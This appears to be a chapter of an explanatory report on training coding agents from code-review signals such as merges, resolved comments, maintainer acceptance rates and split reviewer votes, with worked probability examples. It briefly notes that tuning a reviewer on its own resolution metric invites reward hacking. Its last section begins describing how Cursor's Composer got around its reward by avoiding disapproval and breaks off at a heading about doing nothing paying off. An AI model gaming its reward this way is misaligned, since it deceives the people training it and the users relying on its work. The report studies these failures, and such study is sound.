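Suppose the shop's maintainer asks an agent for a function that works out the delivery charge. Her request reads, "Orders of £50 or more go free. Other orders pay the standard charge." The agent submits a patch. A colleague then comments, "From Monday, members get free delivery too." The maintainer makes these changes herself and merges the result:

```diff
-CURRENCY = 'GBP'
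+CURRENCY = "GBP"
 
 
-def delivery_charge(total):
-    if total < 0:
-        raise ValueError("Negative total")
-    if total > 50:
+def delivery_charge(total, member=False):
+    if member:
+        return 0
+    if total >= 50:
         return 0
-    return 4.95
+    return 5.50
```

She also adds two tests:

```python
assert delivery_charge(50) == 0
assert delivery_charge(10, member=True) == 0
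```

The commit contains five edits to the agent's code.

| Edit | Tests without the edit | Other evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single quotes become double | Pass | A formatter makes the same change; the project has no rule | Taste edit |
| `>` becomes `>=` | Fail for an order of £50 | The request says "£50 or more" | Correction |
| Members get free delivery | Fail for a member | The wish first appears after submission | Scope change |
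| £4.95 becomes £5.50 | Pass | The request says "the standard charge" but gives no amount | Undecided |
| The check for negative totals goes | Pass | None | Undecided |

The second and third edits show that tests alone can't distinguish corrections from other changes. Both edits make a failing test pass, so a procedure that used only tests would label both as corrections, even though nobody had mentioned the membership offer when the agent began.

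The new price could be a correction or a scope change. The agent made a mistake if the standard charge was already £5.50 when it began, perhaps in a settings file that it failed to read, but not if the shop raised its prices that afternoon. A dated price list would show which happened. A test for £5.50 in the same commit wouldn't, because the maintainer could have written it for either reason.

The deleted check is harder to interpret, and deletions like it are common in SWE-chat. Refunds may have negative totals that the check would have blocked, which would make the deletion a correction. The maintainer may dislike repetition and have removed the check because another part of the program already rejects negative totals. Or the shop may have just decided to handle refunds through the same function. The code and test results would be the same in all three cases.

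A trainer can use the agent's patch with only `>=` added, already built and tested in step 5, as the preferred answer in a preference pair for the original request. The membership edit can also become an example if the trainer adds the colleague's comment to the request. The quotation mark edit is useful only for teaching a house style.

The undecided edits are best left out, but then most of the remaining examples would come from projects with thorough tests and reviewers who comment often, and few would show faults that people fix without comment. For new data, the maintainer could settle most of these cases by saying at merge time whether the agent's version was wrong, they wanted something new, or they just preferred it their way.

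## Resolved and ignored comments at Atlassian and Cursor

Few maintainers will explain every edit, so a company that wants to learn from code review usually has to infer people's opinions from their actions. Atlassian, which owns the code-hosting platform Bitbucket, and Cursor both sell AI reviewers that comment on pull requests. Both companies use authors' responses to past comments to decide which comments their reviewers should make in future.

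The main measure is the *resolution rate*, the share of comments followed by a code change that is taken to address them. Resolution is judged for each comment, so it is more specific than a merge label. But each company defines it differently and measures its own product.

### Atlassian's comment ranker

*RovoDev Code Reviewer* (Tantithamthavorn, Zou et al., 2026) describes a system with three stages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote candidate comments, a smaller OpenAI model removed those that did not fit the code change, and a third model estimated whether the code's author would act on each remaining comment. The third model, called the *comment ranker*, is a fine-tuned version of ModernBERT, a small language model suited to classifying text.

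Atlassian trained the ranker on more than 53,000 of the reviewer's own comments. A comment was a positive example if the code's author later changed the line it was attached to, and a negative example otherwise. The ranker scores each new comment from 0 to 1, and the tool posts only those above a threshold that Atlassian chose through trials with users.

This label can be wrong, as the online shop example shows. The reviewer attached "This crashes if a product has no ratings yet" to the `return` line, but the maintainer put the check for an empty list above it. The `return` line changed only because she also added the rounding the designer had requested. Without that unrelated request, a strict version of the rule would have labelled a correct and useful comment as a failure.

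The ranker also takes only the comment's text as input, so it can't check the comment against the code. It can only learn which subjects and wordings tend to precede a code change. When Atlassian switched from GPT-4o to Claude for writing comments, the resolution rate stayed about the same, although the ranker was trained only on GPT-4o's comments. Atlassian considers this a sign of adaptability, but it may also mean that the ranker selects the same kind of comment whichever model writes them.

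The first version of the ranker was trained on about 10,000 comments from a limited set of repositories. When Atlassian extended the tool to all its repositories, the resolution rate fell from about 40 to about 33 per cent. Retraining on the larger dataset brought it back to about 40. Atlassian reports an overall resolution rate of 40 to 45 per cent with the ranker, compared with about 45 per cent for comments by its own engineers. For one week in July 2025, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues report 38.70 per cent for the tool and 44.45 per cent for the engineers.

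The human benchmark is lower than it might seem, because people also write comments that don't request anything. Goldman, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *What Types of Code Review Comments Do Developers Most Frequently Resolve?* that, in a sample from open-source projects, 9.0 per cent of human comments raised no issue, compared with 0.6 per cent of the AI reviewer's. Similar rates also don't mean that the reviews are similar. In Atlassian's offline test, only 7 per cent of pull requests had an AI comment that matched a human one in both position and meaning.

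Retraining also can't teach the ranker which comments it was wrong to block, because blocked comments never reach an author and so never get a label. Posting a small random sample of low-scoring comments would fix this, but Atlassian does not describe doing so.

In March 2026, Atlassian tried using its review history without training on it. The tool looked for a similar past issue in the same repository and gave the reviewing model either the old code change alone or the change with its review comments. Atlassian reports a resolution rate of 31.92 per cent without this history, 36.86 with the old change, and 41.90 with the change and its comments. This is unusually direct evidence that comments can give a model useful information that the diff lacks.

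The size of the gain is less certain. The control group had 7,777 of the 15,616 runs, almost exactly half, while the group with both kinds of history had only 875. Atlassian therefore seems to have compared all the control runs with only the test runs where it found a suitable past issue. Projects with records orderly enough to provide one may act on more comments anyway.

### Bugbot's learned rules

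Cursor's reviewer, Bugbot, looks for bugs in pull requests. Since 8 April 2026, the release date of Cursor's *Bugbot Learned Rules and MCP Support*, it has also been able to turn responses into written rules for a repository. Zhao, in *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*, describes the process:

1. Bugbot collects reactions to its comments, developers' replies, and human reviewers' comments about problems it missed.
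2. It turns these into candidate rules.
3. It evaluates the candidates against new pull requests as they arrive.
4. When enough evidence supports a candidate, Bugbot makes the rule active and follows it in later reviews.
5. If an active rule keeps getting negative responses, Bugbot disables it. People can also edit or delete rules themselves.

In the shop, for example, several requests to rename functions might produce the rule "Names of functions that return a mean begin with *average*." The rule would be an extra instruction and would not change the model's weights.

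By the time of the announcement, more than 110,000 repositories had turned on learning, and Bugbot had produced more than 44,000 rules. If each rule belongs to one repository, at least 60 per cent of those repositories had no rules.

Zhao reports that authors resolved 52 per cent of the bugs Bugbot found in July 2025 and 78.13 per cent by April 2026. This rise can't be attributed to the learned rules, because Zhao attributes all the earlier improvement to offline experiments. Cursor changed Bugbot, tested whether the resolution rate went up, and released the change if it did. Using the same measure to choose changes and to report success makes reward hacking more likely, even if nobody intends it. Cursor has not published a comparison of reviews with and without learned rules.

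Cursor uses a language model to judge whether each comment was addressed by the time the pull request merged, but doesn't publish the model's instructions or error rate. The measure excludes pull requests that never merged, so it wouldn't count a comment that persuaded an author to abandon a bad change.

Cursor used its judge to rank rival products as well, and put Bugbot first. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, which counts a comment as resolved if a person marked its thread as resolved on GitHub, has a different order:

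| AI reviewer | Addressed by merge, according to Cursor's judge | Thread marked as resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 78.13% | 67.2% |
| GitHub Copilot | 46.69% | 72.9% |
| OpenAI's Codex | 45.07% | 54.8% |

Both sets of figures may be accurate. They come from different projects, and people can close a thread without changing anything, which would raise the second figure but not the first. A buyer who compared only one column would misjudge how settled the ranking is.

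Cursor's rules also have a problem that Asada and colleagues found at GA technologies, which is that a rule can go unused without a clear reason. They tracked 464 rules extracted from review comments, each of which had at least one chance to be used over 65 days. The reviewing model cited 259 of them as the basis for a comment. Of these, 195 led to a comment that the tool did not withhold, and 94 led to a comment followed by a recorded code change. The model never cited the other 205, and the records don't show whether the situations they covered never arose or the model overlooked them.

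Even a citation is weak evidence that a rule is useful. Asada and colleagues read 79 further comments that cited 12 of the rules, and 45 of the comments requested no change. In 27 of those, the model treated the rule as applicable but its aim as already met or something the author could deal with later. The team also could not reliably pick out the good rules in advance. Ranking rules by features such as length and keeping the top half would have kept 53.8 per cent of the rules that later produced a visible comment, compared with 49.2 per cent for a random choice.

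Bugbot uses people's responses as well as how often it applies a rule, which should help. But a naming rule can get responses every day, while a rule about a rare and expensive fault may not get its first for months. If Bugbot promotes rules based on the amount of evidence, it will tend to learn the naming rule first.

### How often AI comments lead to changes

Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, studied AI reviewers that projects run through GitHub Actions, GitHub's system for automating tasks. They collected 22,326 AI comments and analysed 4,486 of them, along with 1,166 human comments from the same projects. They used one model to classify whether each comment contained a specific request, and another to classify whether later changes carried it out. In tests on comments whose files had later changed, the labels for whether a comment had been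 addressed matched human labels about 91.5 per cent of the time.

Authors addressed 60.0 per cent of the human comments. They addressed 19.2 and 6.5 per cent of the comments from the two tools that commented on particular blocks of code, and 4.2 and 0.9 per cent from the two that reviewed a whole file at a time. Short comments, comments with code in them, and reviews that a developer had asked for were more likely to lead to changes. Many of the other comments gave authors nothing to act on. Of the most popular tool's comments, 40.4 per cent had no specific request, and some only summarised the code.

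These tools mostly ran on models that are now very old, so the rates are a poor guide to current AI reviewers. The study's check on measurement remains more useful. People examined 50 comments from each source, all on files that had changed after the review. Developers had addressed 80 per cent of the human comments, 36 per cent of those on blocks, and 26 per cent of those on whole files. A program that counted any change to the file as a response would have been wrong about roughly three-quarters of the sampled whole-file comments.

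*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, from July 2026, covers newer agents and many more comments (54,791, from 342 Python repositories). It also has much higher acceptance rates, partly because it relies on people marking threads as resolved. To analyse which comments were useful, it added those where someone had replied that they had made the fix, and removed those that only an AI agent had resolved. By this measure, people accepted about 67 per cent of comments on faults in the code's behaviour and about 74 per cent of comments on how easy the code was to read and maintain.

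Comments that included an edit the author could apply directly were also accepted more often, at a rate of 75.5 per cent compared with 64.6 per cent for those without one. The 653 comments that gave no explanation had the highest acceptance rate, 83.7 per cent. Most of these were about documentation, layout or names, where the author could see the point at once. Still, a statistical model that combined all these features scored only 0.58 at telling accepted comments from the rest, where guessing scores 0.5.

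The researchers then read 470 discussions of comments that were still marked unresolved. In 114 of these, the developer had accepted the comment but hadn't closed the thread. In 112, the code was intentional, often for reasons the agent couldn't see, and in 67 the comment was wrong. Developers questioned or disagreed with 39 comments, put off 25, and considered the issue an acceptable trade-off in 19. Most of the others needed more discussion or were handed to someone else.

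Zhao's announcement treats Bugbot's unresolved findings as false positives. In this study's discussions of Cursor's comments, developers called only 12.6 per cent of the suggestions incorrect. All of these comments had received a reply, so the share may differ among those that developers ignored. But unresolved findings clearly include much more than false positives.

### Reading silence, approval and closed threads

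Most comments get no reply. In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, developers had replied to 1,056 of 15,652 unresolved comments, or 7 per cent. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found replies to 31,073 of 332,693 comments by CodeRabbit, another AI reviewer, or 9 per cent. Developers accepted 36.4 per cent of the comments they answered and rejected 56.3 per cent, and the rest led to discussion. These shares can't be applied to the other 91 per cent, because a developer who disagrees has more reason to reply than one who just fixes the problem.

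Ratings are rare too. In one trial, Atlassian's engineers rated comments in 4 to 8.8 per cent of runs. *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (2024) reports that about 10 per cent of automated review comments at Google received explicit feedback, although code authors resolved about 40 per cent. Labelling most comments therefore requires using events that nobody intended as feedback.

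| Event | One explanation | An opposite explanation | Record that would help to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| The commented line changed | The author fixed the reported fault | The author renamed a variable on that line and left the fault | A test for the fault, run before and after the change |
| Someone closed the thread without changing the code | The comment was wrong | The comment was right, but the author put off the fix | A reply, a linked issue or a later pull request with the fix |
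| Nobody replied | The author agreed and fixed the problem | The author never read the comment | Later edits to the relevant code, and whether the author opened the comment |
| The reviewer approved without comment | The reviewer checked the patch and found nothing wrong | The reviewer barely looked | Time spent viewing each file, and later bug fixes to the same code |
| The author clicked thumbs down | The comment was false | The comment was true, but trivial or inconvenient | A short written reason, and a test of the claim |

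In an invented example, 20 of 100 patches are faulty. Reviewers carefully read 50 patches, including 10 of the faulty ones, and find the faults in 7 of those 10. They approve the other 93 patches without comment, and 13 of these (14 per cent) are faulty. If the platform recorded which patches the reviewers had read, a trainer could separate the approved patches into two groups. Of the 43 that were read, 3 (7 per cent) are faulty, and of the 50 that were not, 10 (20 per cent) are faulty. The fault rate among all 100 patches was also 20 per cent, so approval of an unread patch adds no information.

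Viewing times can also mislead, because a reviewer may leave a file open without reading it. Engineers may also object to being timed. Tests avoid both problems but cover only comments about faults that a test can detect, which usually excludes criticism of the design.

### Small fixes and design criticism

Goldman and colleagues sorted 4,000 of the Atlassian reviewer's comments by subject and counted how often a later commit changed the exact line.

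| Subject of the comment | Resolution rate |
|---|---|
| Readability, such as names and unused variables | 43.3% |
| Bugs | 41.9% |
| Maintainability, such as tests, logging and security | 36.2% |
| Design, such as structure and architecture | 28.6% |

(The model that sorted the comments agreed only moderately with people, so the boundaries between the groups are blurred.)

Part of the gap comes from the way Atlassian measures resolution. An author can fix a bad name on the line where the comment appears, but may respond to a design comment with a new file, a change elsewhere or a second pull request. Goldman and colleagues add that design problems need more understanding and discussion, so developers may hesitate to act on them.

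Training a ranker on these outcomes rewards it for giving design comments low scores. If every comment outside the first three groups was about design, removing all the design comments would raise the overall rate only from about 39 to 40 per cent. Posting only readability comments would raise it to 43.3 per cent, but the tool would no longer report any bugs.

The resolution rate also doesn't match what developers say they value. *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models in Fine-Grained Review Comment Classification* (2025) cites a survey in which software practitioners ranked comments on functional defects, validation, logic, interfaces and the choice of solution as the most useful. They considered comments on documentation, code organisation and visual layout less useful.

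The case for filtering is that even bad comments take time to read. At the lowest rate that Sun and colleagues found, an author would have to read about 110 comments for each one worth acting on. At 40 per cent, it would be two or three. Lin and colleagues also point out that developers have to check a comment before rejecting it. Developers rejected 35.8 per cent of the CodeRabbit comments about functional faults as invalid. After checking a dozen false alarms, an author may well skip the next comment, even if it describes a serious design flaw.

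This is a good argument for filtering, but it doesn't justify using the same threshold for every subject. A comment is worth posting if *pv* > *k*, where *p* is the probability that the author acts on it, *v* is the time saved if they do, and *k* is the time it takes to read and check. Suppose *k* is two minutes, a better name saves four minutes in the long run, and a better design saves two hours. At Atlassian's rates, the readability comment saves an average of 0.433 × 4 = 1.7 minutes, less than the two minutes spent checking it, and the design comment saves an average of 0.286 × 120 = 34 minutes. A ranker that estimates *p* accurately and uses a threshold of 0.4 would post the readability comment and block the design comment.

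Nobody can measure *v* this neatly, which is probably why companies use *p* instead. An AI comment about design would also have little value if a human reviewer was going to make the same point. Atlassian recommends that its tool handle the kinds of comments developers usually resolve, while people concentrate on higher-level improvements. Reviewers have room to shift their attention this way, since 46.0 per cent of the human comments that Goldman and colleagues sampled at Atlassian were about readability.

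It is unclear whether people then use the time to review designs. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues report that pull requests with the tool's comments had an average of 2.87 human comments, compared with 4.45 for those without. The comparison was not randomised, and they do not say which kinds of human comment became less common.

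## Maintainers who disagree, in METR's review of AI patches

In March 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study in which it asked maintainers which AI patches they would merge. For comparison, it mixed in human patches that their projects had merged long before, and the maintainers turned down about a third of these human patches. This casts doubt on an assumption behind training on merge labels, that another maintainer would have decided much the same way.

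### What the maintainers saw and decided

METR recruited two maintainers of the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one of the documentation tool Sphinx and one of the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 AI patches and 47 human ones, covering 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. The AI patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. (METR's counts of test-passing patches add up to 265, so the 296 seem to include 31 that failed the benchmark's tests and that it used only for a side check.)

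The reviews took place on GitHub, in private copies of the projects as they stood when each issue was open. METR did not reveal who had written each patch, only that some authors were human. Each maintainer accepted the patch or requested changes, estimated how far it had got towards being mergeable (from 0 to 100 per cent), and gave the main reason for any refusal:

- **Core functionality:** the patch does not fix the issue, or has bugs.
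- **Breaks other code:** the patch damages something unrelated.
- **Code quality:** the patch is verbose or ignores the project's standards.

Some refusals had no recorded reason, and METR counted them as "other".

The maintainers accepted 68 per cent of the human patches. METR treated this as the best score anyone could expect and divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with 34 per cent of its patches accepted would score 50. On average, the adjusted rate was 24.2 percentage points below the share of patches that passed the tests, compared with 34.9 points without the adjustment. The two gaps imply that about 58 per cent of the models' attempts passed the tests and that maintainers would have merged about 23 per cent, which the adjustment raises to 33.

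METR's standard error of 2.7 points for the adjusted gap is too small, because it leaves out the uncertainty in the 68 per cent acceptance rate for human patches. With only 47 human patches, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55 to 81 per cent, which would put the gap between about 16 and 30 points. Dividing by 0.68 also assumes that maintainers sometimes refuse good patches but never accept bad ones. If they also accept one bad patch in ten, a model with a 34 per cent acceptance rate writes good patches 41 per cent of the time, rather than the 50 per cent that dividing by 0.68 gives.

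METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. This assumption probably matters little, because a valid patch failed the tests on only one of the 27 issues in the side check.

METR doesn't claim the models were incapable of writing mergeable code. Each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a patch after review. METR also expects better prompting would fix many of the quality problems. The study covers one benchmark and one way of running the agents, and its newest model is now more than a year old. METR found weak evidence that acceptance was improving more slowly than test scores, but it largely disappears when METR includes only models that were the best available at release.

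### What the 68 per cent contains

The 68 per cent comes from comparing one maintainer's decision now with a project's decision years ago, and several things had changed in between. METR did not measure how often two maintainers agree. It divided the scikit-learn patches between the two maintainers at random, so they reviewed different ones.

The reviewer may be a different person from the original one, with different tastes. The project's standards may have risen, so a patch that was good enough then would need more work today. The issues are old, and a maintainer may no longer remember why a workaround was necessary. The original reviewers could also see the results of the project's automated tests and style checks, which METR could not run on the old versions. METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed a set of tests, but a careful reviewer might still have asked for changes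 that a working style check would have made unnecessary.

Selection also lowers the figure. The sample included only human patches that somebody had already accepted, and some of those decisions must have been close. A second decision on a borderline patch will often differ from the first, even if nobody's standards have changed. But a maintainer who recognised a patch from the project's own code might have been more inclined to accept it.

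METR could have separated some of these causes by having both scikit-learn maintainers review the same patches, and having one of them review those patches again a few months later. Differences between that maintainer's first and second decisions would have shown the amount of inconsistency, and any further differences between the two maintainers would have shown the amount of real disagreement.

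The maintainers' progress estimates suggest that many of the patches they refused were close to mergeable. They rated the human patches about 90 per cent of the way to mergeable on average, and rated 85 per cent of them at 80 or higher. Since they accepted only 68 per cent, at least half of the refused human patches must have been rated 80 or higher. In ordinary review, the author of such a patch would probably have made a small change and the project would have merged it.

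### Ranking two patches from one decision each

Suppose a trainer wants a preference pair from two patches for the same request. Maintainers would accept the better one with probability 0.68 and the other with probability 0.34. A different maintainer reviews each patch, and their decisions are independent. Then the labels rank the patches

- correctly with probability 0.68 × 0.66 = 0.45,
- wrongly with probability 0.32 × 0.34 = 0.11, and
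- equally with probability 0.68 × 0.34 + 0.32 × 0.66 = 0.44.

When one patch's chances are twice the other's, 44 per cent of these comparisons produce no training pair, and about one in five of the remaining pairs trains the model to prefer the worse patch. For two patches of nearly equal quality, the labels would be close to random.

Maintainers' reasons for refusing patches can break some of the ties. Both maintainers refuse in 21 per cent of comparisons. If one reports a bug and the other complains only of verbose code, the trainer can rank the verbose patch higher. If three-quarters of the refusals of the better patch are about code quality and the rest about functionality, and the proportions are reversed for the worse patch, the reasons would rank another 12 per cent of all comparisons correctly and 1 per cent wrongly.

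A progress score breaks nearly all the ties. If each maintainer forms a score with random, bell-shaped error of the same size and accepts any patch above a fixed threshold, acceptance rates of 0.68 and 0.34 imply that the patches' average scores are 0.88 standard deviations apart. The difference between two scores has √2 times the standard deviation of one score, so the better patch gets the higher score with probability Φ(0.88/√2) = 0.73, where Φ(x) is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of x.

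| Record for each patch | Right order | Wrong order | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decision | 45% | 11% | 44% |
| One decision, with a reason for refusal | 57% | 12% | 31% |
| One progress score | 73% | 27% | 0% |

The score improves on the plain decisions less than it appears to, because a trainer who broke the ties in the first row by tossing a coin would already get 67 per cent right. Scores also let the trainer discard close calls. But if the trainer keeps only the 56 per cent of comparisons with the largest differences, which is as many as the plain decisions would rank, about one in six is still backwards, because a finer scale records the maintainer's opinion in more detail but doesn't correct it when it is wrong.

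Reasons for rejection also show what kind of progress a model has made, which the table doesn't capture. METR found that maintainers accepted hardly more patches from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many attempts now failed only on code quality instead of failing the tests. A trainer who looked only at merges would have missed this improvement.

Maintainers can also write their reasons down before they see any patch. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark by Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects defined what "mergeable" meant for each of 150 tasks and spent more than 40 hours on each. They divided their criteria into blockers, which would stop a merge, and weighted non-blockers such as readability.

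One task asks for a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that prints every warning in a program. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and printed the rest directly. The output is the same, but if somebody later changed where `LOG_WARNING()` sends its text, only the first line of these warnings would go to the new place. This counts as a blocker in the task.

The graded score gives zero to any patch that fails a blocker, so a patch with one such flaw scores the same as one that does nothing. This probably happens often on the 50 hardest tasks, where Opus 4.8, the best model in June 2026, scored 13.4 per cent, compared with 51.8 per cent on the full set.

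### Split votes in OpenStack and Qt

Some projects have long recorded several opinions on the same version of a patch. *Code Reviews with Divergent Review Scores* (Hirao, McIntosh and colleagues, 2020) studied two projects from OpenStack, a cloud computing platform, and two from Qt, a toolkit for building applications. Reviewers in these projects give scores from −2 to +2. A score of +1 or −1 is an opinion. Only core members can give a +2, which approves the patch, or a −2, which blocks it.

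Of 49,694 patches with more than one reviewer, between 15 and 37 per cent, depending on the project, received both a positive and a negative score on the same version. Projects eventually merged an average of 71 per cent of the patches whose opposing scores were equally strong. The result depended heavily on the order of the votes:

| Votes on the same version | Eventually merged, range across the four projects |
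|---|---|
| +2, then −2 | 43–58% |
| −2, then +2 | 75–94% |
| +1, then −1 | 69–81% |
| −1, then +1 | 65–90% |
| +1, then −2 | 19–59% |

(Some of these groups are tiny. The 75 per cent is three patches out of four.)

Reviewers often split over something other than the code. In Nova, one of the OpenStack projects, 61 per cent of the strongly split patches that were merged had no revision to address the objection, usually because the objection was about timing. A senior member would give −2 to keep a patch out while the project prepared a release, then withdraw the score. A trainer who treated that −2 as a judgement of the patch would penalise code that the project later accepted as it was.

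Other disagreements were never resolved. In one Qt review, a core member approved a patch and another blocked it, wanting it to cover more. The two argued for five days. The patch's author never joined the discussion, abandoned the patch a month later, and never submitted another to that project.

### Error, convention and preference

Maintainers can disagree about the code itself for different reasons. Suppose three maintainers of the online shop review the first `mean_rating` function. One approves it by mistake, because he hasn't noticed that it crashes on an empty list. Another rejects it because it breaks a project convention: the shop's other functions all round their results. The third rejects it out of personal preference, because she likes to see the sum and the count on separate lines.

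When reviewers' votes split, one reviewer often seems to have made an error. Hirao and colleagues read 630 patches with a +1 and a −1 and judged that 407 involved no real disagreement. In most of those where the +1 came first, the second reviewer had found a problem that the first had missed. By contrast, only 12 of 305 strong splits involved no real disagreement.

One way to identify an error is to ask the reviewer to look again. *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment* (2018) did this with developers who had disagreed with the majority about whether a patch was correct, without telling them they were in the minority. Of the eight who replied, five changed their answer. One of the three who didn't had noticed a small difference that others might ignore, so that answer was not really a mistake.

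A project's earlier code reflects its conventions. *Does Code Review Promote Conformance?* (Sri-iesaranusorn, Kula and Ishio, 2021) compared 27,736 OpenStack patches before and after review, and found that review moved them closer to the coding patterns of patches the project had already accepted. Many conventions are also written down. Zarzycki found rules on code conventions in 74.4 per cent of the instruction sets that projects give their agents.

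People can agree well when a rule is explicit. In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026), two raters judged whether automatic checks correctly expressed projects' written rules, and they agreed on 94 per cent of 150 checks, with a kappa of 0.72. In *Fidelity Probes for Specification--Code Alignment* (2026), five experts judged whether reported gaps in a software specification were genuine. They were unanimous on only 6 of 18 findings, with a kappa of 0.13, partly because they disagreed about which behaviour the specification should keep. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but the second is closer to what a maintainer does when no rule applies.

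A reviewer's decision counts as preference when the reviewer stands by it and no rule or earlier code supports it. This makes it easy to overestimate how often reviewers act on preference, because a decision based on an unwritten convention that nobody has found would also count.

### Averaging, conditioning and modelling each reviewer

The simplest remedy is to collect more decisions and count them. With three independent decisions on each patch in the earlier example, the counts rank the two patches correctly 69 per cent of the time, rank them wrongly 10 per cent of the time and tie 22 per cent of the time. With five, the figures are 79, 7 and 13 per cent. Most of the benefit comes from breaking ties, and five decisions per patch require ten reviews for each comparison. Few projects have that many. In the two Qt projects, 67 and 84 per cent of patches had only one reviewer.

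Averaging works best against occasional, independent errors. It fails when most reviewers miss the same fault. If two of the shop's maintainers overlook the crash and one reports it, the majority approves the faulty function. An average also can't distinguish a patch that everybody finds mediocre from one that half the reviewers love and half would never accept.

*The Impact of a Low Level of Agreement Among Reviewers* (Hirao, Ihara and colleagues, 2016) suggests that patch owners choose reviewers who often agree with others' decisions. That might speed up a review, but a trainer who selected labels the same way would get consistent data by discarding dissent, including dissent from reviewers who notice more problems.

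Conditioning on the project means giving the model that predicts verdicts the project's rules and earlier code along with the patch. The model can then learn that rounding is expected in one project and unwelcome in another, instead of learning an average that suits neither. Conditioning also avoids the problem with Meta's models, which learned one company's conventions as if they were general. The drawbacks are that each project has less data than all of them combined, and that the model will learn a project's bad habits as readily as its good ones. Conditioning on the project also can't settle a disagreement between two of its maintainers.

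In METR's review, the adjusted gap between tests and maintainers was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. These differences might support conditioning, but Sphinx and pytest each had only one reviewer. The pytest project may have unusually demanding standards, or METR may have recruited an unusually demanding reviewer, and the data are not enough to tell which.

The third remedy models each reviewer. In its simplest form,

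P(reviewer *r* accepts *y*) = σ(*q*(*x*, *y*) − *s*ᵣ),

where *q* is the quality of the patch, *s*ᵣ is the reviewer's strictness, and σ is the same function as in DPO. An acceptance from a strict reviewer then counts for more than one from a lenient reviewer, and the trainer can use *q* as the reward. A single number can't represent one maintainer who likes long names and another who likes short ones, so modelling tastes takes a separate weight for each feature and many more decisions per person.

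To estimate strictness fairly, reviewers must also see comparable patches. METR's random split of the scikit-learn patches would allow this, but reviewers usually choose what to review. Among the 20 most active reviewers that Hirao and colleagues examined, 16 were more likely to disagree with a run of positive scores than with a run of negative ones. The other four, who never blocked a patch that others liked, were senior members in managerial roles and seemed to join late to push through high-priority work. A model fitted only to their scores would rate them as lenient, even though they had mostly chosen patches that the project needed.

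Modelling each reviewer separately preserves disagreements that averaging would remove, but it can also treat a reviewer's mistakes as preferences. The trainer must also decide whose preferences the finished agent should follow, and a new maintainer has no review history to learn from.

### Criteria that are not in the patch

All three remedies assume that the reasons for a decision lie in the patch, the project or the reviewer's taste in code. *Knowledge-Based Pull Requests* (2026) points out that reviewers also judge whether a change belongs in the project and how much work it will take to maintain, which the final code often doesn't show.

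*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners with code review experience about how they handle AI pull requests. Many apply conditions before they read the code closely, and 41.8 per cent required evidence that a known human would maintain it. Asked what makes them postpone or skip a review, 64.9 per cent chose a vague or generic AI-written description, and 33.9 per cent chose a contributor who had not answered earlier comments. A reviewer who skips a pull request for one of these reasons may leave no comment, and if the project later closes the pull request, the record contains only *m* = 0.

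Respondents also said how willing they would be to accept various changes without further explanation if the automated checks passed. For a refactoring that claimed to leave behaviour unchanged, 52.3 per cent were likely to accept it from a human author and 19.7 per cent from an AI. Rahman and colleagues treat this difference as an upper limit, because the question about AI always came second and put more emphasis on human explanation. Respondents may also act differently when reviewing a real pull request.

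If the answers are roughly right, the same code can receive different merge labels depending on who submits it and whether anyone promises to maintain it. METR's blind reviews mostly excluded these considerations, so its labels are better evidence about the code than ordinary merge labels are, but worse evidence about what a project would merge. A trainer with ordinary merge labels could get closer to METR's conditions by adding the author's history, the named owner and the release schedule as separate inputs to the model that predicts verdicts, then holding them constant when the model scores new patches. This works only for circumstances that somebody recorded, so it could account for release dates, which are often public, but not for a maintainer's private doubt that the contributor will still be around in six months.

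## How Cursor's Composer learned to avoid disapproval

Most of the records described so far reach a trainer weeks or months after somebody made them. Cursor has trained its coding model, Composer, on reactions that were only hours old. They came from people using Composer in Cursor's editor, not from pull request reviewers. The case still matters for code review, because Cursor described two ways in which the model got around its reward, and a trainer who rewarded an agent for reviewers' approval could easily leave the same gaps. (SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026, according to The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*. By early December it had renamed Cursor "Grok Build", as Smith (2026) reports in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*.)

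### A new version every five hours

In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described the process:

1. Cursor releases a *checkpoint*, a saved version of the model, to users.
2. It collects billions of tokens from their interactions with that checkpoint and converts their responses into rewards.
3. It adjusts the model's weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely.
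4. It runs the new version on its own tests to check that nothing has become significantly worse.
5. If the results are good, it releases the new version.

One round takes about five hours. Cursor also trains Composer on simulated tasks, but finds the user much harder to simulate than the computer. Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes recognize a simulated environment and behave differently in it.

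The speed matters because this training works best with *on-policy* data, which comes from the version of the model that the trainer is updating. Suppose users complain that Composer changes too many files, and an update fixes this. Further training on the old complaints would make the model change even fewer files, past the point users wanted. Jackson and colleagues say that the signal is noisy even with fresh data, and that seeing progress requires large batches.

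Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which compares versions by giving them to different users. The agent's edits persisted in the codebase 2.28 per cent more often, users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and delays fell by 10.3 per cent. Cursor doesn't publish the starting rates, the number of users or the margins of error. If the changes are relative, a persistence rate of 60 per cent would have risen to 61.4 per cent. *Recursive Model Improvement* (Robinson, 2026) still lists user feedback as part of how Cursor improves its models.

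### When doing nothing pays

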